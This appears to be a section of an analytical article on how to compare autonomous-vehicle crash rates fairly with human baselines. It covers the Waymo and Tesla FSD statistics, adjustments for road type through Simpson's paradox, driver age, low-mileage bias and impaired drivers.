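Injury categories also depend on who assigns them. Companies use NHTSA's labels of minor, moderate and serious, while police officers use a different scale and usually judge injuries without medical training. In older data on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Blincoe and colleagues found that 63% of people whom police had classed as incapacitated had only minor or moderate injuries, and about 26% of those classed as uninjured were hurt. For serious injuries, Waymo uses police labels for both its own crashes and the human baseline, which should cancel some of these errors. But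 for injuries of any severity, it compares company reports with police reports.

Airbag deployment is probably the best compromise. It doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of an injury, and there are enough cases for a useful comparison, with about 80 Waymo crashes against 437 expected at the human rate. Nobody has estimated how many human airbag crashes go unreported, so Waymo makes no correction. If police miss some, the true human rate is higher and Waymo's reduction is larger than the published 82%.

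### Incidents that are not crashes

A crash rate leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision, such as illegally passing a school bus. Texas officials counted at least 19 cases of Waymo's cars doing this in Austin in the first months of the 2025–26 school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo announced a software recall in December 2025 but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. By January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, at least one of them after the recall, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

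The US National Transportation Safety Board published preliminary findings on the violation of 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit, so the incident doesn't count toward Waymo's crash rate. It should still count against the service, even though a human made the final mistake, because remote assistance is part of the service.

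Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. A count of 24 violations therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at stopping for buses. The natural measure of exposure would be the number of times a vehicle meets a stopped bus. The bus had cameras that record vehicles failing to stop, so a school district could collect much of the data for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

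Interference with emergency services is harder to measure. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of it, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* specifies that the warning covered police, fire trucks and ambulances. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance could cause a patient's death, and no crash database would record the connection. Stranded cars are also not counted unless someone hits them. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta when its cars had trouble with floods, according to a headline carried in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

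A car can also cause a crash without touching anything, for instance by braking so suddenly that two vehicles behind it collide. The Standing General Order covers these crashes if the automated car contributed or allegedly contributed. Waymo leaves them out of its comparison because police data don't count vehicles that made no contact. It also leaves out crashes in which its own car was legally parked. These exclusions make the two definitions match, but the comparison can't show whether robotaxis cause more no-contact crashes than people do. It also omits near misses, which NHTSA declined to collect because of the burden on companies.

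### Whether fault should count

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. The argument for counting only crashes the driver caused is that a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymo cars, and possibly in another five.

The argument against counting only at-fault crashes is that good drivers also avoid other people's mistakes, and odd driving can provoke a crash for which the other driver gets the blame. A robotaxi that braked for no clear reason might often be hit from behind but rarely be at fault. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and the confidence interval for the 40% figure includes zero difference. Fault is also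 a matter of judgement, and here the company wrote the description used as evidence.

An analyst who counts only at-fault crashes has to do so for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's ten at-fault crashes in 50 million miles give a rate of 0.20 per million miles, which is 95% below the human rate of 4.06, but the human figure includes drivers who did nothing wrong. If each human crash has one driver at fault and involves 1.8 vehicles, the human at-fault rate is about 2.3, and the reduction is 91%. This is still well above the 68% reduction for all crashes, so counting crashes regardless of fault gives the more cautious estimate for Waymo.

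## How risk differs by road type, and how that distorts a comparison

Comparing the incident rates of two groups of drivers can be misleading if they use different roads, even when both rates use the same definition of an incident and accurate mileages. The risk of death per mile is much lower on a motorway than on a country road, whoever is driving. The problem is especially serious for driver assistance, because people choose where to switch it on and do most of their assisted miles on motorways.

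### Death rates by road class

American agencies compare classes of road by deaths per vehicle-mile driven. The simplest split is between rural and urban roads. In 2024, rural roads had 1.56 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles and urban roads had 1.01, according to NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026). Rural roads accounted for 31% of the miles driven and 41% of the deaths.

Agencies also sort roads by functional class, meaning their role in the network. Interstates and other freeways are motorways. Arterials are the other main through roads, collectors connect them with neighbourhoods, and local roads lead to individual homes and businesses. The rates below are the deaths for each class in the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Persons Fatally Injured in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2026), divided by the mileage in FHWA's *Functional System Travel* (2025). The rate in the last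 row is from NHTSA instead.

| Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, 2024 | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Interstates | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Other freeways | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Arterials | 1.92 | 1.57 |
| Collectors | 2.22 | 1.16 |
| Local roads | 1.57 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 1.56 | 1.01 |

The rates for local roads are the least certain, because states estimate travel there with models or other indirect methods.

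Rural and urban motorways together had 0.56 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.51 on all other roads. A system that drove only on motorways, exactly as safely as people do there, would therefore have a death rate 53% below the 2024 national average of 1.19.

A robotaxi service that avoids motorways has the opposite problem. The urban average of 1.01 includes motorways, which carry 37% of urban miles. Excluding motorways, the urban rate is 1.30. A service that matched human drivers on city streets would therefore look 28% worse than people when compared with the urban average, and 9% worse when compared with the national one.

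Most of the difference between rural and urban death rates occurs within each class of road. If rural traffic were distributed across the classes in the same proportions as urban traffic, its death rate would fall only from 1.55 to about 1.43. A baseline therefore needs to account for both the class of road and whether it is rural or urban.

The human baseline also needs to come from a recent year. From 2015 to 2024, the rural rate fell from 1.92 to 1.56 deaths per 100 million miles while the urban rate rose from 0.81 to 1.01, so the rural rate fell from 2.4 times the urban rate to 1.5 times. The change was larger on major urban roads. *Motor Vehicle Fatalities, Vehicle-Miles, and Associated Rates by Highway Functional System*, a table from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, gives a 2014 rate of 0.84 for urban arterials and non-interstate freeways combined. By 2024, the rate for the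 same group was 1.32. An operator that used the older figure would be comparing its cars with drivers on much safer streets than the ones its cars use today.

### Why the rates differ

Speed makes crashes deadlier because doubling a car's speed quadruples its kinetic energy. According to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), 72% of rural crash deaths were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 28% of urban crash deaths.

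But speed alone cannot explain the difference, since motorways are the fastest roads and among the safest per mile. They keep opposing traffic apart, exclude pedestrians and cyclists, and use slip roads instead of crossings. On a country road, traffic may move nearly as fast with only a painted line between the two directions. A vehicle had crossed the centre line or the edge line, or left the road, in 63% of rural deaths and 36% of urban deaths.

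City streets have more places where paths cross. In the IIHS figures, 34% of urban deaths and 17% of rural deaths happened at junctions, and pedestrians made up 26% of urban deaths and 7% of rural deaths. The rural death rate is one and a half times the urban rate overall, but twice the urban rate when pedestrians and cyclists are excluded.

Distance from a hospital probably adds to the rural death rate. NHTSA reports that 67% of drivers killed in rural crashes died at the scene, compared with 50% in urban crashes. A longer wait for help could explain the difference, but so could more violent crashes, which kill people sooner, and the percentages cannot separate the two effects.

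Drunk driving and speeding explain little of the difference between rural and urban death rates. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30% of deaths in both settings, and speeding-related crashes accounted for 28% of rural deaths and 29% of urban ones. Even without the deaths involving an impaired driver, the rural rate is about one and a half times the urban rate.

### Crashes and deaths can point in opposite directions

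Road type affects both how often crashes happen and how likely they are to be fatal, and the road types with more frequent crashes often have less deadly ones. On dense city streets, cars turn, park and queue close together, so they collide often, but mostly at low speed. Crashes on fast rural roads are rarer but more likely to be fatal.

Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which the company prepared for European regulators, breaks down its cars' collisions in North America by road class. With people driving, and with automatic emergency braking and similar features available, Teslas had 4.7 times as many airbag crashes per mile on local roads as on motorways. The national death rate on local roads is only 1.6 times the rate on motorways. The comparison is rough, because Teslas and their owners are not typical of the country, but it shows how much the gap between road types can depend on which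 outcome is counted.

In 2024, the United States averaged about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and one death for every 157 crashes, based on the totals in NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*. The other two rows in this table are illustrative.

| | Crashes per million miles | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| National average | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Dense city streets | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Fast rural roads | 1.2 | 2.0 |

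A robotaxi that works only on the city streets and drives exactly as well as people do there would have twice the national crash rate and half the national death rate. A driverless lorry that matched people on the rural roads would have a crash rate 37% below the national average and a death rate 67% above it. An operator could cite whichever outcome suited it and a critic could cite the other, but neither comparison would show how well the vehicle drives.

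This pattern doesn't hold for all city driving. The death rate is low on local streets but high on urban arterials, at 1.57 per 100 million miles. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers off the motorways were in about 25% more crashes and about 30% more fatal crashes per mile than drivers nationwide. A national baseline would have made a robotaxi there look worse on both outcomes.

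### How a worse system can look safer

Differences in road mix can also reverse a comparison on a single outcome. In this illustrative case, the system has 20% more crashes per million miles than people do on each type of road.

| | Motorways | City streets | Share of miles on motorways | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.10 |
| System | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90% | 1.56 |

The overall rates are averages weighted by miles:

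humans: 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 4.0 = 3.10

system: 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 1.56

The system appears 50% safer overall, although it is worse on every road type. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the system does most of its driving on the types of road where everyone crashes less.

To remove the effect, an analyst can recompute the human rate as if people had spread their miles like the system:

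0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.30

The rate ratio is then 1.56 / 1.30 = 1.2, which is the true ratio on each road.

Even a moderate road mix can make the system look better than it is. With these rates, it appears safer than people once motorways make up more than about 47% of its miles. Road mix can also hide a real improvement. A system that had 20% fewer crashes per mile than people on every type of road, but drove only in cities, would have 3.2 crashes per million miles and look slightly worse than the human average of 3.10.

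Reweighting needs both human and system rates for each type of road. If an operator publishes only one overall rate, nobody outside the company can tell a safer system from one that drives on safer roads.

### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

The best-known real case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, which can change lanes and handle junctions under the driver's supervision. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical blog post by Motorhead (2026), Tesla was advertising in November 2026 that FSD had a ninth as many major collisions as human drivers.

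Tesla classes a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys in the Tesla, and as minor if none deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. It attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the preceding five seconds, so a crash still counts as an FSD crash if the driver takes over at the last moment.

The size of the claimed benefit depends on the comparison group. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported these figures from Tesla in February:

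| | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 5.3 million | 0.19 |
| Human driving a Tesla with active safety features | 2.18 million | 0.46 |
| Human driving a Tesla without them | 0.86 million | 1.16 |
| US average | 0.66 million | 1.52 |

FSD goes eight times as far between major collisions as the US average. But people driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, already go 3.3 times as far as the average, so FSD goes about 2.4 times as far as they do. Most of the advertised gap therefore comes from comparing Teslas with other vehicles, not from whether FSD is on.

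The July figures gave almost the same result. *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported one major collision per 5.5 million miles with FSD, against one per 2.2 million for people driving Teslas with active safety features. For minor collisions, the figures were one per 1.6 million miles with FSD and one per 717,000 for those drivers.

Tesla's US average also counts crashes differently from the figure for its own cars. Tesla says it divides national mileage by the number of vehicles in a NHTSA sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. That number includes the other vehicles in each crash, and a car can need towing even if none of its airbags fired. Tesla counts its own cars only when a restraint fires, so the human count is broader and makes human drivers look worse. Tesla points out that crashes missing from police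 records would have the opposite effect, though police are less likely to miss a crash serious enough to require towing.

The government sample has no breakdown by road type that matches Tesla's, so Tesla assumes that the ratio of crash rates on motorways to those on other roads is the same for the whole country as for people driving Teslas. It justifies this by the size of its American fleet, which has more than three million vehicles spread across every state. The "US average" for city driving therefore depends partly on the crash rates of Tesla drivers.

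### What Tesla changed in 2025 and 2026

Until late 2025, Tesla's quarterly safety figures focused on Autopilot, an older and simpler driver-assistance system. Tesla designed it for motorways, as *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* explains, but compared its record with an average for all roads. According to EVMagz, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025, and its best result was one per 7.63 million in early 2024. The figures also varied by season, and were usually best in the first quarter and worst in the fourth.

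In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for FSD, with definitions of major and minor collisions and a split between motorways and other roads. Press reports did not always preserve that split. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* gave 2.9 million miles per major collision for FSD and 505,000 for the average driver, while thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading* gave 5.1 million for FSD. The two FSD figures probably differ because they cover different road types, since the later European dashboard listed one major FSD collision per 2.9 million miles off motorways and one per 5.0 million on all roads.

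In 2026, Senator Markey's office published a letter to NHTSA that questioned Tesla's claim, based on a revised method, of 85% fewer crashes. A Reuters investigation in May found that the company's statistics exaggerated the benefit about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*. That is close to the 3.3-fold difference in crash rates between the US average and people driving Teslas with active safety features.

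The European dashboard improves on these reports by giving collision counts and miles for four classes of road, so outsiders can check the effect of road mix. Tesla also spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, including how it assigned collisions to FSD or to the driver. By September 2026, the dashboard covered about 70,000 FSD users in five European countries, according to EVWire.

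### How much of the benefit comes from the roads

Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies driver assistance, adjusted Autopilot's crash rate for road type years before Tesla published such detail. Tesla had reported that cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas with only active safety features. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Goodall accounted for Autopilot being used more on motorways, and the reduction fell to 10%. He also estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would raise the reported crash rates by 11%, which matters for comparisons with the general public.

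Goodall's results are for an older system, so they don't show how safe FSD is. The same adjustment for FSD uses the dashboard's figures for January to October 2025, when cars using FSD drove 1.9 billion miles in North America. The human baseline is people driving Teslas with active safety features.

| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of human miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Human major collisions per million miles | Difference |
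|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% lower |
| Local | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% lower |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% lower |
| All roads, human rate reweighted to FSD's roads | | | 0.20 | 0.39 | 49% lower |

Road mix exaggerates FSD's advantage but doesn't create it. FSD has a lower rate on every class of road, so the comparison doesn't reverse as it does in the worked example. Adjusting for road mix also changes the result less than it did for Autopilot. For minor collisions, the same reweighting reduces the difference from 61% to 53%.

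Dividing roads into four classes removes more of the distortion than dividing them into two. If an analyst groups all roads except motorways together, FSD's major-collision rate on them is 55% below the human rate. But FSD drives a smaller share of those miles on local streets, and a larger share on arterials, than human drivers do. Adjusting for that reduces the difference to 52%.

The advertised comparison with the US average needs a larger correction, because only 35% of the country's miles are driven on motorways. Tesla assumes that the ratio between crash rates on motorways and other roads is the same for the average driver as for people driving Teslas. If that is right, the average driver's crash rate would fall by about a quarter on FSD's mix of roads.

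Changes in road mix can also distort trends. FSD's overall rate of major collisions fell by 20% from 2024 to 2025, even though drivers were using it more in cities, where driving is harder. With the road mix held constant, the rate fell by 29%. The motorway rate rose by 17%, but that could easily be due to chance.

The same shift makes it harder to tell whether FSD is becoming less safe. Motorhead argues that it is, and notes that the share of FSD miles off motorways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. At the dashboard's rates, that change would raise the overall collision rate by about 7% even if the system drove no worse. In the post's count of crashes from NHTSA's reports on Tesla's driver assistance, airbag crashes in the first nine months of 2026 were 160% higher than a year earlier on motorways and 186% higher elsewhere. To tell whether the driving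 has deteriorated, an analyst would have to divide each count by the miles driven on that type of road.

### When drivers switch it on, and when they take over

Miles driven with FSD differ from miles driven without it in more than road class. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the situation is, and that any of these could affect when drivers use the system. It describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates.

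Even modest selectivity about when drivers use FSD could make it look much safer than people. Suppose FSD and people each drive 100 million miles on the same class of road and are equally safe in the same conditions. Of the 200 million total miles, 10% are hard, with heavy rain or roadworks, and have 1.5 collisions per million miles. The other 90% are easy and have 0.3. If drivers use FSD only on easy miles, it has 30 collisions, while people have 54 because they drive all the hard miles. FSD then looks 44% safer, which is close to the 49% difference that remains after adjusting for road class.

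That example is close to a worst case. If hard miles make up 5% of FSD's driving and 15% of the human driving, the false benefit falls to 25%. Nobody outside Tesla knows which pattern is closer to reality. Selection could also make FSD look worse than it is if people switch it on when they are tired, although Tesla's monitoring recorded fewer signs of fatigue per mile on motorways with FSD than without it.

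Drivers also step in when FSD makes a mistake, and the five-second rule cannot correct for the crashes they prevent, because it only assigns collisions that happened. Carrier Management (2026) reports that seven former Tesla data labellers, who had helped train the system, told Reuters they would not trust FSD to drive them. Their view is compatible with a low collision rate, because the statistics measure FSD with an alert person ready to intervene. For the same reason, the statistics are weak evidence of how safe Tesla's robotaxis would be without a supervisor.

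The cars differ as well. Tesla limits the FSD group to vehicles with its Hardware 4 computer, while the human group includes older Teslas as long as they have active safety features. Tesla treats its cars without these features, mainly early Model S and Model X cars, as the best stand-in for ordinary American vehicles, which average 12.6 years old. These Teslas covered only about 161 million miles in the 2025 data and had 189 major collisions. Their owners and uses may differ from those of ordinary cars of the same age.

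Within Tesla's fleet, the same sensors detect collisions whoever is driving, which is an advantage over comparisons that rely on police reports. But they are poor at detecting collisions with pedestrians. A two-tonne car that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 60 km/h loses only about 2 km/h, less than the 8 km/h that defines a minor collision. Unless a restraint fires, a pedestrian's death might count as neither major nor minor. This affects FSD and human driving alike, so it need not bias the ratio between them. However, pedestrians are about a quarter of the people killed on urban roads, and the ratio may be a poor measure of the risk to them.

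### Tesla's answer

Tesla argues that the fairest comparison is within its own fleet, since both groups then have the same make of car and method of detection. It presents the US average as additional support, with limitations that could move the result in either direction. This is a good defence of the smaller claim, that major collisions are about half as frequent with FSD on similar roads, but not of the claim that they are a ninth as frequent as the US average, which Tesla itself describes as uncertain.

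The company also cites automatic emergency braking, which is more common than crashes. On each class of road in North America, it activated 73% to 84% less often per mile with FSD than with people driving. The lower rate is a good sign, but if FSD and the emergency brake rely on the same cameras, both may miss the same object, and the count of activations would then leave out that danger.

Tesla's tests in Europe come closer to measuring the software alone, because trained operators there intervene as little as possible. On motorways, arterials and collectors, emergency braking again activated much less often with FSD than with ordinary drivers. On local streets, the rates were similar, at 683 activations per million miles for FSD and 654 for people. In North America, where customers decide when to use FSD and when to take over, the corresponding rates were 56 for FSD and 344 for people.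 The European FSD rate is imprecise because it comes from only 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, and Tesla partly blames software changes during the tests. Still, it is consistent with human choice and supervision accounting for part of the benefit on city streets.

The same European programme covered 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla blamed on FSD. At the North American rate for people driving Teslas with active safety features, we would expect fewer than one major collision over that distance, so the result is weak evidence. By July, customers in Europe had driven 41.9 million kilometres with FSD on motorways with no major collisions and 23.8 million on other roads with six, according to IT之家. Tesla calculated that FSD was 5.2 times as safe as human driving overall but 2.8 times as safe off motorways, so the overall European figure also depends on the mix of roads.

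Tesla could remove much of the effect of drivers' choices about when to use FSD by comparing cars instead of miles. It would calculate the collision rate of subscribers' cars over all their miles, including those the owners drive themselves, and compare it with the same cars' rate before the subscription began. The rate should fall if FSD prevents collisions, but stay about the same if drivers merely keep the hardest miles for themselves. Tesla had more than 1.48 million subscribers by mid-2026 and records collisions whether FSD is on or off, so it already has most of the data for this study.

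## Which human drivers to compare with

Human crash rates depend on who is driving, even on the same roads. An operator can therefore make a system look better or worse by choosing whether to compare it with teenagers, pensioners, sober commuters or taxi drivers.

### Crash rates by age

The latest US rates by driver age come from IIHS, which divided the number of drivers in fatal crashes in 2022 by mileage from a national travel survey. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) covers crashes of all severities in 2014 and 2015. The table puts both sets of figures into the same age bands and gives vehicle-level rates per 100 million miles for cars and light trucks.

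| Driver's age | All police-reported crashes, 2014–15 | Fatal crashes, 2014–15 | Fatal crashes, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 907 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 20–24 | 572 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 25–29 | 526 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 30–39 | 328 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 40–49 | 314 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 50–59 | 315 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 60–69 | 241 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 70–79 | 301 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 80 and over | 432 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

Both sets of fatal-crash rates are highest for the youngest and oldest drivers. Ratios within a column are more reliable than ratios between columns, because the columns use different mileage surveys. Across all ages, the fatal-crash rate rose from about 1.5 to 2.5. The number of drivers in fatal crashes rose by about 25%, while estimated mileage fell by about 25%, from 2.46 trillion miles a year to 1.84 trillion, so much of the apparent increase in risk may come from the change of survey. If 1.5 were the right baseline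 and an operator used 2.5, a system no safer than people would appear 40% safer.

Inexperience and immaturity explain much of young drivers' higher crash risk. According to Weast's IIHS overview, *Teenagers*, young drivers speed more and often fail to recognise hazards, and their risk is especially high in the first months after getting a licence.

The right side has a different main cause. Older drivers are more likely to die when they crash, and a simple formula separates this frailty from the frequency of crashes:

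driver deaths per mile = crashes per mile × driver deaths per crash

Li, Braver and Chen, in *Fragility versus excessive crash involvement as determinants of high death rates* (2003), used this division to study American drivers. They found that the driver death rate per mile was 13 times as high at age 80 and over as at ages 30 to 59. In the AAA Foundation's more recent data, drivers aged 80 and over had 38% more crashes per mile than drivers in their 40s, but 3.4 times as many fatal crashes. Their crashes were therefore about 2.5 times as likely to be fatal.

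In the same data, drivers aged 80 and over died more than six times as often per mile as drivers aged 30 to 49. But the death rate of people outside these drivers' vehicles was only about 22% higher than for drivers aged 30 to 59. *Older drivers*, an IIHS overview by Cox, reports that frailty was also the main factor in data for 2016–23.

Frailty may not fully explain older drivers' higher fatal crash rate. *A Re-Assessment of Older Drivers as a Road Safety Risk* (Langford, Koppel and colleagues, 2006) cites evidence that drivers aged 75 and over still had 30–45% more fatal crashes per distance than expected after allowing for frailty. For drivers in their 70s, though, the overall crash rate shows little sign of worse driving. In the AAA Foundation's data, they had slightly fewer police-reported crashes per mile than middle-aged drivers, and IIHS's *Crash rates for drivers in their 70s drop*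 (2020) reports the same pattern.

Passenger frailty affects robotaxi death rates too. A service that carried mostly elderly passengers could have a higher death rate than one that carried students, even if both had the same crashes. Comparing airbag deployments avoids this problem, as it does for empty cars.

Crash rates also vary with age, which an overall average doesn't show. The AAA Foundation's figures imply an average of about 374 crashes per 100 million miles, excluding drivers of unknown age. Every age group from 30 to 79 has a lower rate, and together these groups drive about three-quarters of the miles. A system with 20% fewer crashes than average would have about 299 per 100 million miles, which is 24% more than drivers in their 60s. Age also matters when a system's users are older or younger than the general public, which is why Goodall adjusted for the age of Tesla's drivers.

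### People who drive little

Drivers who drive few miles tend to have more crashes per mile, whatever their age. Researchers call this low-mileage bias because it can make a group that drives little seem less competent than it is.

Janke argued in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk* (1991) that crashes don't increase in proportion to distance, even among equally good drivers. People who drive little do much of their driving on congested city streets with two-way traffic, while people who drive a lot do most of theirs on motorways. Janke noted that 2.75 times as many crashes per mile happened off motorways as on them.

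Suppose two equally skilled drivers each have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 2.75 on other roads. One drives 4,000 miles a year, 10% of them on motorways, and the other drives 16,000 miles a year, 60% of them on motorways.

low-mileage driver: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2.75 = 2.58 crashes per million miles

high-mileage driver: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.75 = 1.70 crashes per million miles

The first driver looks 51% more dangerous per mile, though both drive equally well on any given road. Janke suggested replacing mileage with "induced exposure", which uses drivers who were not at fault in their crashes as a sample of who is on the road.

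Hakamies-Blomqvist, Raitanen and O'Neill (2002), in *Driver ageing does not cause higher accident rates per km*, compared accident rates in a Finnish survey of 1,559 drivers aged 65 and over and 310 aged 26 to 40. Both groups had about 0.1 accidents per driver. Per million kilometres, the older group had 10.8 accidents and the younger group 8.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among people who drove similar distances each year, they found no evidence of higher risk with age. In both groups, people who drove more had fewer accidents per kilometre.

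Langford and two other researchers repeated the comparison in 2006 with 47,502 Dutch drivers. After matching drivers by yearly distance, they found that most of those aged 75 and over were safer than drivers in other age groups. Risk seemed to rise with age only among the tenth or so of older drivers who drove very little, and that rise was not statistically significant.

Langford and colleagues studied a single age group in New Zealand, asking drivers aged about 80 and over how far they drove each week and whether they had crashed in the past two years.

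| Distance driven per week | Drivers | In a crash in the past two years | Yearly crashes per 10 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km or less | 110 | 12% | 568 |
| 21–50 km | 284 | 10% | 281 |
| 51–100 km | 301 | 12% | 153 |
| 101–200 km | 132 | 12% | 78 |
| More than 200 km | 69 | 16% | 61 |

The share of drivers who had crashed changed little between groups, although the distances they drove differed more than tenfold. The crash rate per unit of distance was therefore about nine times as high in the group that drove least as in the group that drove most.

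The main objection is that these studies relied on people's own estimates of how far they drove. Someone who underestimates their mileage can end up in a low-mileage group with an inflated crash rate, so reporting errors alone can produce part of the pattern. When researchers reworked one of the early data sets with odometer readings, the effect shrank but did not disappear. A later study used instruments in the cars of 802 Americans aged 65 and over and also found higher crash rates among those who drove least.

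A second objection is that people may drive less because they drive badly. Older people with poor eyesight or memory often cut back, so a low-mileage group may contain more unfit drivers. In a study of more than 1,200 drivers aged 70 and over in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, those with low mileage did worse on several physical and cognitive tests. But *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers* points out that low-mileage drivers had higher crash rates at every age in the Dutch data, so older drivers' poor fitness can't be the whole explanation.

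Road type can't be the whole explanation either. With Janke's ratio, someone who never used a motorway would have at most 2.75 times the crash rate of someone who used nothing else. The gap was about sixfold in the Dutch data and ninefold in New Zealand. Differences among city streets might account for some of the rest, but reporting errors and fitness to drive probably contribute too. *Are rural older drivers subject to low‐mileage bias?* also questions how well the explanation fits country drivers, who can have low mileage without spending much time on city streets.

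*Risk-Exposure Density* tries to correct for travel patterns by measuring exposure as minutes per mile multiplied by the number of trips. Per mile driven, the risk of a driver's death at age 70 and over was 1.73 times the risk at ages 60–69 for men and 2.08 times for women. With the new measure, the ratios fell to 1.09 and 1.22. The new measure probably overcorrects. It stays the same if someone doubles the length of every trip at the same speed, and ratios so close to 1 would mean that frailty adds little to the risk, although other data show that it is important.

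A robotaxi covers far more miles a year than most people, but it drives them on city streets, so it doesn't get the lower incident rate per mile that high-mileage drivers usually get from motorway driving. Excluding motorways from the human baseline removes much of this difference in roads, but not the part of low-mileage bias that comes from differences in fitness to drive.

The bias also gives "the average driver" two meanings. In the New Zealand figures, averaging each driver's rate gives about 226 crashes per 10 million kilometres. Dividing all the crashes by all the distance gives about 141, because people who drive more count for more. A system with a rate of 180 would be safer than the first average but not the second. Waymo divides total crashes by total miles, as do Teoh and colleagues. That baseline is stricter, and it is the right one for estimating how a city's crashes would change.

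### Without the impaired drivers

Drunk drivers raise the average human death rate far more than their mileage would suggest. Nobody logs how many miles they drive, so a correction needs an assumption. Suppose impaired drivers cover 2% of miles and crashes involving them account for 30% of deaths, the actual share of deaths in 2024. The rest of the driving then has 70% of the deaths and 98% of the miles:

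0.70 / 0.98 = 0.71

Removing impaired drivers lowers the baseline by 29%, which would reduce the 2024 national rate from 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles to 0.85. A system 20% better than the average driver would have a rate of 0.95, which is 12% higher than the rate for sober drivers.

The result depends little on the share of miles assigned to impaired drivers. The baseline falls by 29% if they cover 1% of miles and by 26% if they cover 5%. The result depends more on which crashes the analyst removes. The calculation above leaves out every death in a crash with an impaired driver, including those in which a drunk driver hit a sober one. Sober drivers and robotaxis both risk being hit by drunk drivers, which is a reason to keep those deaths in the baseline.

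Counting drivers instead of deaths keeps those crashes in the sober group's record. Suppose a fifth of all drivers in fatal crashes are impaired and they again cover 2% of miles. Sober drivers then have a fatal-crash rate of 0.80 / 0.98 = 0.82 relative to the average. A system in 20% fewer fatal crashes than the average driver would now be 2% better than the sober driver, not 12% worse. This calculation is fairer for a fleet whose count includes crashes that other drivers cause.

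Analysts should also avoid correcting separately for age and alcohol, because the corrections overlap. According to IIHS, 38% of the drivers aged 16 to 59 who died in cars and light trucks in 2024 were over the 0.08 blood-alcohol level, compared with 10% of those aged 70 and over. Removing impaired drivers from the baseline therefore removes some of the excess risk among younger drivers.

### An attentive driver in simulation

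A sober driver can still be distracted, so Waymo compares its software with a simulated driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict, such as a car pulling out of a side street. Analysts put this simulated driver in a conflict and check whether it avoids a collision. They can then put Waymo's software in the same situation.

The simulation measures how often a conflict becomes a crash. A rate per mile needs another number:

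crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that become crashes

If the modelled driver crashes in 40 of 100 simulated conflicts and the system crashes in 25, the system has 38% fewer crashes in the same conflicts. But if the system gets into conflicts 1.6 times as often per mile, the two have the same crash rate per mile. Attentive people may avoid many conflicts by slowing down early or leaving more space, and a test that starts when the conflict does can't measure this.

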